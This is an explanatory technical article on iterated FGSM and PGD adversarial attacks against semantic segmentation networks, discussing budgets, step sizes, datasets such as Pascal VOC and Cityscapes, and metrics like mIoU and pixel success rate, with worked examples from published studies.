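# Targeted and untargeted iterated FGSM attacks on semantic segmentation, and the effect of the target class

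## Segmentation networks and small adversarial changes to an image

Semantic segmentation assigns every pixel of an image one class from a fixed list. Given a photograph of a street, a segmentation network returns a map of the same size, with each pixel labelled, for example, as road, car or pedestrian. Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, list automated driving, video surveillance and robotics among the uses of semantic segmentation.

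Segmentation networks, like other neural networks, can fail on images that someone has altered very slightly to cause errors. The alteration is called an adversarial perturbation, and the altered image is called an adversarial example. A common way to compute the perturbation is the iterated fast gradient sign method (I-FGSM), which changes the image in many small steps and uses the network's gradients to choose the direction of each step. An untargeted attack aims for any wrong labels, while a targeted attack aims for labels the attacker chooses, such as the least likely class at each pixel, a class meaning "background", or the labels of a different scene.

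Segmentation is a dense prediction task, which means it produces an output for every pixel. Depth estimation and optical flow are also dense prediction tasks, but they output distances and motions, so they have no classes for an attacker to target.

### From pixel values to a single loss

A digital colour image usually holds three whole numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, each between 0 and 255. A segmentation network uses these values to compute one score, called a logit, for each class at every pixel. A logit can be any real number, and the predicted label at a pixel is the class with the highest logit. With K classes and N pixels there are K × N logits. A full-size image from Cityscapes, a street-scene dataset with 19 evaluated classes, produces nearly 40 million.

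Metzen and colleagues describe how FCN-8s, an early and prominent design, computes these scores. An encoder adapted from an image classifier reduces the photograph to a coarse grid of features that represent what is in it. A decoder then enlarges the grid to the size of the image, and two side paths add finer detail from earlier layers, which sharpens the outlines of objects.

Softmax turns the K logits at a pixel into probabilities. It takes the exponential of each logit and divides by the sum of all the exponentials:

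pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zₖ is the logit of class k and pₖ is its probability. The probabilities are positive and add to one. Suppose a network has three classes, and its logits at some pixel are 4 for road, 2 for car and 1 for pedestrian. The probabilities are then about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the predicted label is road.

Cross-entropy measures how badly these probabilities fit a given label. It is the negative logarithm of the probability of that label, so it is close to zero when the network is confident in the label and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. At the pixel above, the cross-entropy is 0.17 for the label road and 3.17 for the label pedestrian. To obtain one loss for the whole image, the usual practice is to average over the pixels:

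L = (1/N) Σᵢ −log pᵢ(yᵢ)

where yᵢ is the label at pixel i and pᵢ(yᵢ) the probability that the network gives to it. Training changes the network's weights so as to lower L on a large set of labelled images. The attacker leaves the weights alone and changes the image. If the labels in the formula are the correct ones, the attacker wants L to rise, and this is the untargeted attack. If they are the attacker's own labels, the attacker wants L to fall, and the attack is targeted.

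The average loss over pixels is a rough measure of how many labels are wrong. A pixel whose correct class has a probability of 0.0001 adds 9.2 to the sum, about as much as 87 pixels whose correct class has a probability of 0.9. Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out in *TsallisPGD* that a few such pixels, all already misclassified, can dominate the average. The loss may then keep rising while the number of wrong labels hardly changes.

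### The white-box setting and the budget

The attacker uses the gradient of the loss L with respect to the image to raise or lower L. This gradient measures how much L would change if each colour value moved a little. An attacker who has the network can compute it by backpropagation, the same procedure that computes gradients during training. This is a white-box attack, which NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines as one made with full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. For segmentation, *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation* (Maag, Resner and Fischer, 2024) describes the white-box setting as full access to the model, its parameters and the loss used in training. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system and can at most submit inputs and observe the results. Gray-box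 attacks lie in between. NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical. It concedes that white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions, but justifies studying them as a test of how a system holds up against the worst possible adversary.

A second condition limits how far the image may change. The budget, written ε, is the largest amount by which any single colour value may differ from the original. On the 0 to 255 scale, ε = 4 allows a value of 100 to become anything from 96 to 104. Many papers rescale colour values to the range 0 to 1 and write the same budget as 4/255. The limit applies to each value separately, so an attacker may change every colour channel of every pixel by the full ε at once, as long as all values stay between 0 and 255.

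Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017), in *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, tested eight values of ε from 0.25 to 32. They found errors in all their networks even at 0.25, and stopped at 32 because the perturbation is conspicuous by then. They say changes become visible at about 4, but they also call a perturbation of exactly that size imperceptible, so the threshold is evidently approximate. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, show a photograph of a dog with changes of up to almost 10 that they also call imperceptible. The network labels regions of the altered picture as train and person. The two papers probably differ on visibility because ε caps only the largest change. A perturbation can reach 9 at a few pixels and stay near zero elsewhere, whereas one step of the fast gradient sign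 method changes practically every value by the same amount.

An 8-bit image file stores pixel values as whole numbers, and rounding to the nearest one would erase any change smaller than half a level. Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed (2022) acknowledge in *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attack for Semantic Segmentation* that neither their attack nor any of those they compare it with produces valid 8-bit images. Results at budgets below 1 therefore describe a network that receives the altered values directly rather than through an image file.

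The damage depends much more on how the changes are arranged than on their size. Xie and colleagues checked this by randomly shuffling their perturbations before adding them to the images. For one network, FCN-VGG, the mean intersection over union (an overlap score with a maximum of 100) was 65.49 on the original images, 4.09 on the attacked images, and 65.47 on the images with shuffled perturbations.

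### Why segmentation is harder to attack than classification

An image classifier gives one label per image, and an attack on it succeeds once that label changes. An attack on a segmentation network has to change the label at every pixel with a single perturbation. Rony and colleagues count one constraint for an attack on a classifier and more than two million for an attack on a Cityscapes image of 2048 × 1024 pixels. Croce, Singh and Hein (2023) observe in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* that even on smaller images, an attack must flip at least 100,000 decisions, preferably in few iterations.

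An attacker can change over six million colour values in a Cityscapes image, three for each label. Each label depends on a whole region of the image, called its receptive field, not just the three values at its own pixel, so the attack cannot be split into two million separate problems. *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (2016) defines the receptive field as the image locations connected to the output through the layers of the network.

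The receptive fields of neighbouring outputs share most of their area. *Self-supervised Learning with Fully Convolutional Networks* (2020) states that in networks built from common classifiers, adjacent positions of the coarse output grid are typically 32 image pixels apart, while each receptive field is usually much more than 64 pixels wide. The overlap matters most for outputs that are close together, because a pixel's influence on an output drops steeply with distance from the centre of the receptive field.

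The attacker therefore cannot choose the perturbation for each label independently. Metzen and colleagues describe the result as competition between pixels, a conflict that does not arise in a classifier with a single output. Raising the red value at one point may bring one label closer to changing while making a neighbouring label harder to change, but the point can have only one red value. The gradient of the averaged loss adds the two effects, and its sign is that of the larger one.

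Context also makes segmentation models harder to attack. According to *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (2026), these models use neighbouring pixels and the overall content of the scene to smooth or correct local predictions. Pixels near the edges of objects or in complicated textures still change labels more easily, while other areas stay relatively stable.

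Attacking a segmentation network can also take a lot of memory and time. Rony and colleagues needed about 22 GiB of graphics memory to compute gradients for one full-size Cityscapes image on the HRNetV2 W48 network. They say a typical recent attack takes up to a few seconds per image on classifiers, and tens or hundreds of seconds on larger segmentation models.

According to Matyasko and colleagues, early attacks simply maximised the averaged cross-entropy and converged slowly, which led to the mistaken belief that segmentation models are inherently more robust than classifiers. Stronger attacks later showed that they are just as vulnerable. In one Cityscapes example from Rony and colleagues, a perturbation of at most 0.53 on the 0 to 255 scale causes the network to mislabel more than 99% of the pixels. An attack's failure may therefore be due to a poor search for the perturbation rather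 than a robust network.

### Pascal VOC and Cityscapes

Pascal VOC is one of two datasets that recur in experiments on these attacks. It grew out of an annual competition that ended in 2012, and *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, by Everingham, Eslami and colleagues, describes its images as photographs from Flickr. It has twenty object classes: person, six animals, seven vehicles and six household objects such as chairs and bottles. All other pixels belong to a 21st class, "background". *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes Challenge 2012 (VOC2012) Development Kit*, by Everingham and Winn (2012), counts 1,464 training and 1,449 validation images for segmentation. Researchers often test on a subset, which varies between papers. Arnab and colleagues used 346 images and Xie and colleagues used 736, so small differences between published VOC scores mean little.

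Cityscapes consists of street scenes filmed from a moving car in 50 cities, most of them German. Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016) report in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* that 5,000 of the images have detailed labels, which took more than an hour and a half per image. Of these, 2,975 are for training, 500 for validation and 1,525 for testing. The organisers withhold the test labels, and attack studies commonly use the 500 validation images. The annotators used 30 classes, but the evaluation includes only 19 because the others are too rare. These 19 include surroundings such as road, buildings, vegetation and sky as well as objects, and there is no background class.

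The figure of two million labels applies to Cityscapes at full resolution. Arnab and colleagues halved the width and height of the images because some networks needed too much memory, and Maag and colleagues also worked at 1024 × 512. At that size, each image has about half a million labels.

### Three meanings of "background"

Pascal VOC includes background as a class, so background pixels have a correct label and the network outputs a background logit at every pixel. An attacker can therefore choose background as the target for the whole image, and if the attack succeeds, the network predicts no objects. Cityscapes networks have no background logit, so this attack is impossible there, and an attacker who wants an inconspicuous result must pick another target.

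Void pixels are pixels without a label. Everingham and Winn explain that VOC marks a five-pixel-wide border around objects as void because the annotators did not trace outlines exactly, and does the same with objects that are too difficult or too small to label. A void pixel may belong to any class, including background. Cityscapes annotators also chose void where the content was unclear. Both datasets exclude these pixels from training and scoring. The network still predicts an ordinary class for them, since it has no logit for void. Rony and colleagues also drop void pixels from the loss during an attack, but the attack can still change their colour values, which can affect the labels predicted for nearby pixels.

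"Background" has a looser sense in attacks that hide one kind of object. When Metzen and colleagues remove pedestrians from a street scene, they use the word for every pixel that the network did not label as pedestrian. This includes cars, road and sky, whose labels the attacker tries to leave unchanged. Cityscapes images also have background in this sense, and how much of an image it covers depends on which class the attacker wants to remove.

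Croce and colleagues note that researchers commonly exclude background pixels from training or scoring, which amounts to treating them as void. They object that a real attacker would not confine changes to the objects in a picture, so they train all their models with a background class and require robustness at every pixel. The choice affects the results, especially on Pascal VOC, where background is the most frequent class. Pixel accuracy with background and pixel accuracy without it measure different things, even for the same network under the same attack.

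## The fast gradient sign method and its iterated form

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) alters an image in a single step. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss once, then moves every colour value by the full budget ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced the method for image classifiers in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). It applies unchanged to segmentation, because the loss over a whole label map is still one number with one gradient.

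### Why one step needs only the sign

Over a short enough distance the loss is close to linear. If δⱼ is the change to colour value j and gⱼ is the gradient of the loss there, then

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σⱼ gⱼδⱼ

Because the budget limits each δⱼ separately, the attacker can make each term of the sum as large as possible without regard to the others. Where gⱼ is positive the best choice is +ε, and where it is negative the best choice is −ε. The whole perturbation is then

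δ = ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

where ∇L(x, y) is the gradient with respect to the image x for the labels y. A colour value with a tiny gradient moves as far as one with a large gradient, since holding it back would not free any budget for the others.

Goodfellow and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why such small changes do so much damage. A linear model computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If the attacker shifts each of n inputs by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by εmn, where m is the average absolute weight. For a fixed ε, this growth is proportional to the number of inputs, so many changes that are each too small to notice can add up to a large change in the output.

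Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 6.3 million colour values in a full-size Cityscapes image has a gradient of size one millionth. According to the linear formula, moving each value by one level in the right direction would raise the loss by about 6.3. If the directions were random, most of the contributions would cancel, and the loss would typically change by about 0.0025. This is why the shuffled perturbations of Xie and colleagues had almost no effect.

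For logistic regression, a linear model with two classes, FGSM gives exactly the most damaging perturbation within the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. FGSM raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25 on the 0 to 1 scale. This budget is large, but the digits are nearly black and white, so they remain readable.

Segmentation networks are further from this ideal. Goodfellow and colleagues note that even in a linear model with several classes, usually no single perturbation aligns with the weights of every class, and a segmentation network has a set of class scores at each pixel. Deep networks are also not linear over the distance that FGSM covers. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) divides the line from an image to its FGSM version into segments on which the network is linear. The line crosses many of these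 segments, more than lines in random directions do. The formula for δ is therefore correct at the starting point, but the gradient can change before the step is complete.

### From one step to many

The obvious remedy is to take smaller steps and compute the gradient again after each. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, proposed this under the name "basic iterative method", now also known as iterated FGSM (I-FGSM). The attack begins at the original image, x₀ = x, and repeats

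xₛ₊₁ = Clip(xₛ + α · sign(∇L(xₛ, y)))

where s counts the steps and α is the step size. The clipping keeps the total change within the budget. For a colour value whose original level was x, it replaces a proposed level v by

Clip(v) = min{255, x + ε, max{0, x − ε, v}}

so that the result lies within ε of the original and also between 0 and 255.

A targeted attack uses the attacker's target map t instead of the correct labels, and subtracts the sign instead of adding it:

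| | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Labels in the loss | correct or originally predicted labels, y | target map, t |
| Aim | raise the loss | lower the loss |
| FGSM | x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y)) | x − ε · sign(∇L(x, t)) |
| I-FGSM | Clip(xₛ + α · sign(∇L(xₛ, y))) | Clip(xₛ − α · sign(∇L(xₛ, t))) |

Both differences are necessary. Changing only the sign would lower the loss for the correct labels, and the network would predict them with higher confidence.

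Kurakin and colleagues set α to 1, so that each value moves by one level per step, and took min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps. They chose this number heuristically, to reach the edge of the budget while keeping the computation manageable. Arnab and colleagues adopted the rule for segmentation and rounded 1.25ε up to a whole number. They therefore took 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20 and 36 steps for their eight budgets from 0.25 to 32.

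Suppose an untargeted attack starts from three colour values of 100, 60 and 253, with ε = 4 and α = 1. The rule gives five steps. The gradients of the first and third values stay positive, while the gradient of the second is negative for the first two steps and positive after that.

| Step | Gradient signs | First value | Second value | Third value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 100 | 60 | 253 |
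| 1 | +, −, + | 101 | 59 | 254 |
| 2 | +, −, + | 102 | 58 | 255 |
| 3 | +, +, + | 103 | 59 | 255 |
| 4 | +, +, + | 104 | 60 | 255 |
| 5 | +, +, + | 104 | 61 | 255 |

The first value reaches its limit of 104 at the fourth step, and clipping holds it there at the fifth. The third stops at 255, the top of the scale, although the budget alone would allow 257. FGSM gives the same results as I-FGSM for these two values, but it moves the second value from 60 to 56 because it uses only the first gradient. I-FGSM corrects the direction and ends at 61.

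I-FGSM moves values in better directions than FGSM but may use much less of the budget. A value needs four steps to reach its limit and the rule allows five, so any value whose gradient changes sign even once ends short of that limit. The second value, for example, ends one level from where it started, while FGSM would have moved it by four.

### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes a gradient step and then moves to the nearest point that the constraints allow. When the constraint is a separate limit on each colour value, clipping finds that nearest point, so I-FGSM is a form of PGD. The targeted attack descends its loss directly, while the untargeted attack increases its loss, which is equivalent to descending the negative of that loss.

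Matyasko and colleagues credit *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) with making PGD the standard test of robustness. Its PGD starts from a random point within the budget rather than from the original image. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L₁-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) treats this random start as the only difference between PGD and the method without it, which it calls by the older name. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a benchmark of segmentation models, makes the same distinction. In its version of PGD, the attacker first adds to each value a random amount drawn uniformly from −ε to ε. The stated reason is that an attack from the original image needs many steps and may still end close to where it began.

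Papers do not use the names PGD and I-FGSM consistently. Halmosi and Jelasity (2023), in *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, call their attack PGD, although it starts from the original image and is therefore effectively I-FGSM. The starting point matters in practice because random starts let an attacker repeat the attack and keep the most damaging result. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), a study of how PGD moves from step to step, uses three random restarts to measure robustness.

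### The true label or the predicted one

The untargeted rules need a label map y. The correct labels are the natural choice, but with single-step attacks they can produce a misleading result. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) found this in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* while studying adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data as a defence. A classifier they trained on FGSM examples made with the true labels was more accurate on new examples made the same way than on clean images.

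They call the effect label leaking. A single step that uses the true label is a simple and predictable transformation of the image, so the network can learn to recognise the transformation and infer the label from it. They count a label as leaked if the network correctly classifies an adversarial example made using the true label, but misclassifies the corresponding example made without it. In an older network trained on handwritten digits, they found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images, too few for anyone to have noticed.

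Label leaking disappeared when the attack did not use the true label, and Kurakin and colleagues recommend replacing that label with the one the network predicts as most likely. The effect also disappeared with iterated attacks, presumably because their output is more varied and harder to recognise. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) found that a random start also prevents label leaking in single-step training.

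For segmentation, this means using the network's own label map for the unaltered image. The attacker then needs no annotated data, and void pixels have labels too. The predicted and true labels give the same loss at every pixel the network labels correctly. But if the network labels a car pixel as road, an attack on the predicted label pushes the pixel away from road and may turn it into car. The attacker must use these original predictions at every step of an iterated attack. Otherwise, once a pixel changed to a wrong label, the next step would push it away from that label, possibly back to the correct one.

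### When iteration helps and when it does not

Recomputing the gradient should make an attack stronger, and in early experiments on classifiers it usually did. Kurakin and colleagues tested FGSM and I-FGSM on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. FGSM halved the classifier's accuracy at the smallest budget, ε = 2, but accuracy fell little further at larger budgets up to 32. I-FGSM reduced accuracy more than FGSM did at budgets below 48.

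I-FGSM had a modest advantage over FGSM on ordinary classifiers. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* gives error rates of about 63% to 69% for FGSM at budgets from 2 to 32, and about 69% to 74% for I-FGSM at budgets from 2 to 16. The advantage was far larger on a network trained on single-step adversarial examples. At ε = 4, this network classified 74.0% of images correctly after a single-step targeted attack but only 25.2% after untargeted I-FGSM, slightly less than a network without this training.

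The experiments of Arnab and colleagues on segmentation are less uniform. Their networks are from 2017 and earlier, so the numbers are of mainly historical interest, but they remain a useful test because the same networks faced both attacks at eight budgets. PSPNet, the most accurate of them on clean images, had these mIoU scores after untargeted attacks (a lower score means a stronger attack):

| ε | VOC, one step | VOC, iterated | Cityscapes, one step | Cityscapes, iterated |
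|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 75.9 | 75.9 | 74.4 | 74.4 |
| 0.25 | 66.8 | 66.8 | 58.5 | 58.5 |
| 1 | 48.9 | 51.1 | 48.9 | 40.2 |
| 4 | 33.8 | 16.5 | 36.3 | 16.4 |
| 16 | 26.7 | 5.2 | 2.8 | 5.7 |
| 32 | 21.2 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 4.3 |

FGSM and its iterated form are identical at ε = 0.25 and ε = 0.5. In both cases the rule allows one step of size 1, which clipping reduces to ε, and FGSM takes the same step.

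Iterated FGSM was stronger than single-step FGSM on all nine VOC networks at ε = 4 and above, often by a wide margin. On Cityscapes, it was stronger on all six networks at ε = 1, 2 and 4, but the single-step attack caught up as ε grew and was stronger on five of the six at ε = 32. Arnab and colleagues did not expect this, because single-step FGSM searches along only one line through the space of images. They suggest that the training data may be responsible, since Cityscapes street scenes vary less than VOC photographs and Cityscapes labels surroundings as well as objects.

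The result at ε = 32 matters little in practice, because a change of that size is conspicuous and a network with an mIoU of 1.9 is no more useful than one with 4.3. FGSM moves almost every value by 32 levels, whereas I-FGSM takes only 36 steps and leaves many values short of the limit if their gradients change sign. Some of the damage from FGSM may therefore come from the amount of noise. Kurakin and colleagues observed on ImageNet that FGSM at very large budgets destroys image content even for people. However, noise alone cannot explain the difference between the datasets, because PSPNet kept an mIoU of 21.2 on VOC under the same budget.

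The reversal at ε = 1 is more interesting because a change of one level is invisible. The single step was stronger on eight of the nine VOC networks, by 1.7 to 8.6 points. The exception was a version of FCN-8s built on ResNet, a deep image classifier.

A possible cause is that the two steps can cancel. At ε = 1, the rule gives two steps of size 1. If the gradient with respect to a colour value keeps its sign, the first step takes the value to its limit and clipping holds it there. If the sign changes, the second step returns the value to its starting point. I-FGSM would then leave part of the image unchanged, while FGSM changes nearly every value by the full budget. The arithmetic is certain, but the explanation is an inference, since Arnab and colleagues do not report how many signs changed.

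Some of the other results fit this explanation. At ε = 2 the rule gives three steps, and a pixel value away from the ends of the 0 to 255 scale cannot return to its starting point in three steps of equal size. The single step was stronger there on only three of the nine VOC networks. The Cityscapes results at ε = 1 fit less well, since cancellation is just as possible there and the iterated attack was still stronger on all six networks, though by less than one point on three of them. Counting the pixel values that return to their original level after the second step would settle whether the explanation is correct.

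A smaller step size would also make cancellation less likely. *DAPAS* (Cho, Jun and colleagues, 2019) used α = 0.25 on VOC to attack DeepLab V3+, a later and more accurate network. At a budget of about one level, mIoU fell from 78.4 to 40.2 after FGSM and to 24.9 after I-FGSM. I-FGSM was the stronger attack here, whereas Arnab and colleagues mostly found the opposite at that budget, which suggests that the problem was their step size rather than iteration itself. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of step size, because the network and the number of steps also changed.

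At a budget of about eight levels, Cho and colleagues measured 38.0 after FGSM and 10.3 after I-FGSM. Their step rule gives ten or eleven steps at that budget, so with α = 0.25, I-FGSM cannot have changed any value by more than about three levels. It did much more damage than FGSM with less than half of the permitted change. FGSM did no more damage at eight levels than at two.

All of these comparisons use white-box attacks. Iteration can be a disadvantage when the attacker computes the perturbation on one network and uses it against another. Arnab and colleagues tested this with perturbations computed on DeepLab v2 at ε = 8. That network kept about 38% of its original mIoU after FGSM and about 19% after I-FGSM. When they fed the same perturbed images to FCN-8s, it kept 66% after FGSM and 86% after I-FGSM. The iterated perturbation is evidently fitted more closely to the network it was computed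 on.

### Later choices of step size and step count

Later comparisons on segmentation networks favour iteration. *A Certified Radius-Guided Attack Framework to Image Segmentation Models* (2023) found PGD stronger than both FGSM and the attack of Xie and colleagues. Researchers still disagree about how many steps an attack needs and how large the steps should be.

Halmosi and Jelasity consider a large number of steps essential. They attacked PSPNet on Cityscapes with a budget of about 7.7 levels and steps of about 2.6. An ordinarily trained network fell from an mIoU of 74.6 to 2.1 after six steps and to 0.64 after 120, so six steps are plainly enough to attack such a network. The extra steps made a much larger difference for DDC-AT, an adversarially trained network that its developers had presented as robust, which scored 28.7 after six steps but 14.28 after 120. Even the lower score was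 too favourable, because another 120-step attack, which also disturbed the network's internal features, reduced it to 0.53.

*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* uses 20 steps, on the grounds that this is enough to compare models. Halmosi and Jelasity's results partly support this. Their six networks rank in almost the same order after six steps of PGD as after 120, with only the two highest-scoring networks changing places. A short attack can therefore rank networks reasonably well while overstating how robust each one is.

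These newer settings also allow a colour value that starts in the wrong direction to reverse and still reach the opposite limit, because their steps add up to a larger multiple of ε. Under the rule of Kurakin and colleagues, the steps add up to at most about 1.25ε when ε is 4 or more. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* takes 20 steps of 0.25ε, which it describes as consistent with common practice, for a total of 5ε. The 120 steps of Halmosi and Jelasity add up to 40ε.

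Steps can also be too small. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) reports that PGD with a step size of 0.01 did less damage than FGSM to classifiers of network traffic, because it did not use the full budget. PGD did more damage than FGSM once the step size reached 0.05. The paper describes the effect as specific to these data, which are tables of measurements rather than images.

Auto-PGD (APGD) removes the need to choose a fixed step size by monitoring the loss and adjusting the step when progress stalls. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) compared it on image classifiers with PGD at seven fixed step sizes, from 2ε down to ε/100. APGD reached the highest loss in every case, whatever the number of steps.

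Recent attacks on segmentation run this method for many steps. Matyasko and colleagues use APGD with 300 steps and one random start for every attack they compare, and note that PGD on the averaged cross-entropy often needs hundreds of steps. They also adopt a technique from Croce and colleagues that starts with a larger budget and shrinks it to ε in stages. In almost every case Croce and colleagues tested, this improved the attack more than extra steps or restarts did.

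## Measuring the strength of an attack on many pixels

An attack on an image classifier either changes the label or fails, so its strength over a set of images can be measured by how often it succeeds. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks in computer vision, gives the usual measure as the percentage of adversarial examples that succeed. For segmentation, the survey uses drops in scores such as pixel accuracy and boundary accuracy.

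An attack that mislabels 60% of an image has neither clearly succeeded nor clearly failed. Rony and colleagues argue that, from a security point of view, an attack can count as successful when most predictions are wrong, even if a few pixels keep their correct labels. How many wrong pixels are enough depends on what the segmentation is used for. In a driving system, mislabeling a distant pedestrian may be fatal, even though mislabeling the whole sky may do no harm.

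### Pixel accuracy and pixel success rate

Suppose an image has N scored pixels. At pixel i, let yᵢ be the correct label, tᵢ the attacker's target, and mᵢ the label that the network predicts after the attack. The sign # stands for "the number of pixels at which". Then

pixel accuracy = #(mᵢ = yᵢ) / N

Rony and colleagues score the attack rather than the network, by the share of pixels at which the attacker's goal is met. This pixel success rate has two forms:

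untargeted success rate = #(mᵢ ≠ yᵢ) / N

targeted success rate = #(mᵢ = tᵢ) / N

The untargeted success rate is one minus the pixel accuracy, so either can be calculated from the other. The targeted success rate must be measured separately, because a wrong label may not be the one the attacker wanted.

Some attacks replace yᵢ with the label that the network gave the pixel before the attack. *SegPAR* (2026), a black-box attack that alters few pixels, maximises the share of labels that differ from this original prediction and uses the correct labels only for the final evaluation. If a network labels 92% of an image correctly, the untouched image already has an untargeted success rate of 8% against the correct labels, but 0% against the predicted ones. Measuring against the predicted labels also counts a pixel as a success when the attack happens to correct it.

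### Intersection over union

Intersection over union (IoU) scores one class at a time. For class k, let TPₖ (true positives) be the number of pixels of that class with the right label, FNₖ (false negatives) the number with a wrong label, and FPₖ (false positives) the number of pixels of other classes that the network labels k. Then

IoUₖ = TPₖ / (TPₖ + FPₖ + FNₖ)

mIoU = (1/K) Σₖ IoUₖ

where K is the number of classes. Every class has the same weight in the mean, however few pixels it has.

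*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) describes two ways an attacker can lower the IoU of a class. Relabelling pixels of the class shrinks the numerator, and spreading its label to other pixels enlarges the denominator. Relabelling does more damage for the same number of pixels. If a class covers ten pixels, relabelling all ten reduces its IoU from 1 to 0, while adding ten false ones reduces it only to 0.5. The paper uses this to compute a lower bound on the IoU of a class under any perturbation of a given size. An attack shows that the IoU can fall at least as far as it did in that attack, but a better attack might lower it further.

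Arnab and colleagues also report an IoU ratio:

IoU ratio = mIoU on attacked images / mIoU on clean images

For PSPNet on VOC, the iterated attack at ε = 4 gives a ratio of 16.5/75.9, or 0.22. The ratio makes it easier to compare networks that start from different scores, but it can overstate the robustness of a network that scored poorly to begin with. Croce and colleagues give figures for two adversarially trained networks on ADE20K, which has 150 classes besides background. At ε = 4, the first network's mIoU fell from 34.7 to 15.1 and the second's from 25.2 to 13.7. The ratios are 0.44 and 0.54, so the second network looks more robust by this measure, although the first still has the higher mIoU under attack. The second network also has the higher pixel accuracy under attack, at 56.2 compared with 45.9.

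### One image under four attacks

A small example shows where such disagreements come from. An image has 100 pixels, 90 of background and 10 of an object, and a network with only these two classes labels every pixel correctly before the attack.

| Result of the attack | Pixel accuracy | mIoU | Untargeted success rate | Match to an all-background target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% | 90% |
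| All pixels become background | 0.90 | 0.45 | 10% | 100% |
| 20 background pixels become object | 0.80 | 0.56 | 20% | 70% |
| All pixels become object | 0.10 | 0.05 | 90% | 0% |
| Every label is swapped | 0 | 0 | 100% | 10% |

When the network labels every pixel as background, the background class has 90 true positives and 10 false positives, so its IoU is 0.9. The object class has no true positives, so its IoU is 0 and the mean IoU is 0.45. When the network labels every pixel as object, the background IoU is 0 and the object IoU is 10/100, or 0.1, which gives a mean of 0.05.

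By pixel accuracy, erasing the whole object is the weakest of the four attacks. By mIoU, turning 20 background pixels into object is weaker than erasing the object, even though it changes twice as many labels. For an attacker who wants the network to label every pixel as background, erasing the object is the strongest attack and turning every pixel into object is the weakest.

Experiments on real networks show the same kind of reversal. Croce and colleagues attacked a robust VOC network at ε = 8 with several loss functions. One attack reduced pixel accuracy to 73.9% and mIoU to 41.3%. Another, whose loss gives more weight to rare classes, reduced accuracy to 77.4% and mIoU to 38.4%. The first attack is therefore stronger by 3.5 points when measured by accuracy, but weaker by 2.9 points when measured by mIoU.

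Matyasko and colleagues report accuracy and mIoU, and summarise their comparison by each attack's average rank over all settings. An average rank is convenient when there are many networks and budgets, but a lead of a tenth of a point counts the same as a lead of twenty points.

### Fixed budgets and smallest perturbations

All the scores above require a perturbation budget, ε. The usual experiment fixes ε, runs the attack and reports the remaining accuracy or mIoU. A budget of 8 is now common. *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, for example, uses it and reports only mIoU.

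The choice of budget can decide which attack looks better. On the robust VOC network of Croce and colleagues, one of their attacks left slightly lower accuracy than another at ε = 4 (88.7 against 89.2) and ε = 8 (73.9 against 74.0), but much higher accuracy at ε = 12 (38.6 against 31.5). A budget can also be too large to distinguish between attacks. Three attacks on DDC-AT, a network that longer attacks showed not to be robust, all reduced accuracy to 0.0 at ε = 8, but left between 0.5 and 2.1 at ε = 2.

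The alternative is to fix the damage and search for the smallest change that causes it. For a required success rate ν, the score of an image is

ε* = the smallest ε at which some perturbation within the budget has a success rate of at least ν

Rony and colleagues set ν to 99%. They concede that any threshold is arbitrary and that a segmentation could also be useless at a lower one. They justify 99% by noting that their attack reaches even this threshold with very small perturbations, often smaller than one step on the 0 to 255 scale.

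I-FGSM needs a budget before it can start, so Rony and colleagues use a binary search to find ε*. They run 20 steps at one budget, then try a smaller budget if the attack reached 99% and a larger one if it did not. Thirteen rounds locate the threshold to within about 0.03 of a level and take 260 gradient computations per image. The search assumes that an attack that succeeds at one budget also succeeds at every larger one. A larger budget permits every smaller perturbation, but I-FGSM is not guaranteed to find one that works.

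Rony and colleagues assign a value of 255, the largest change possible, to each image on which the search fails, so failures can dominate the mean. One attack in their comparison, FMN, had a median of 1.97 and a mean of 96.57 on a Cityscapes network. It failed on about 35% of the images, and these alone contribute about 89 to the mean. The mean here mostly reflects how often the attack failed, so the median is the better description of a typical image.

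Halmosi and Jelasity avoid the problem by treating each failed attack as an infinitely large perturbation and plotting, for each ε, the share of images that need a larger perturbation. They also plot this curve for thresholds below 99%, such as 90%, where an attack that stalls at 97% wrong pixels counts as a success. The curves for lower thresholds somewhat overstate the network's robustness, because the attacks were still run to reach 99% and may have changed the image more than 90% required.

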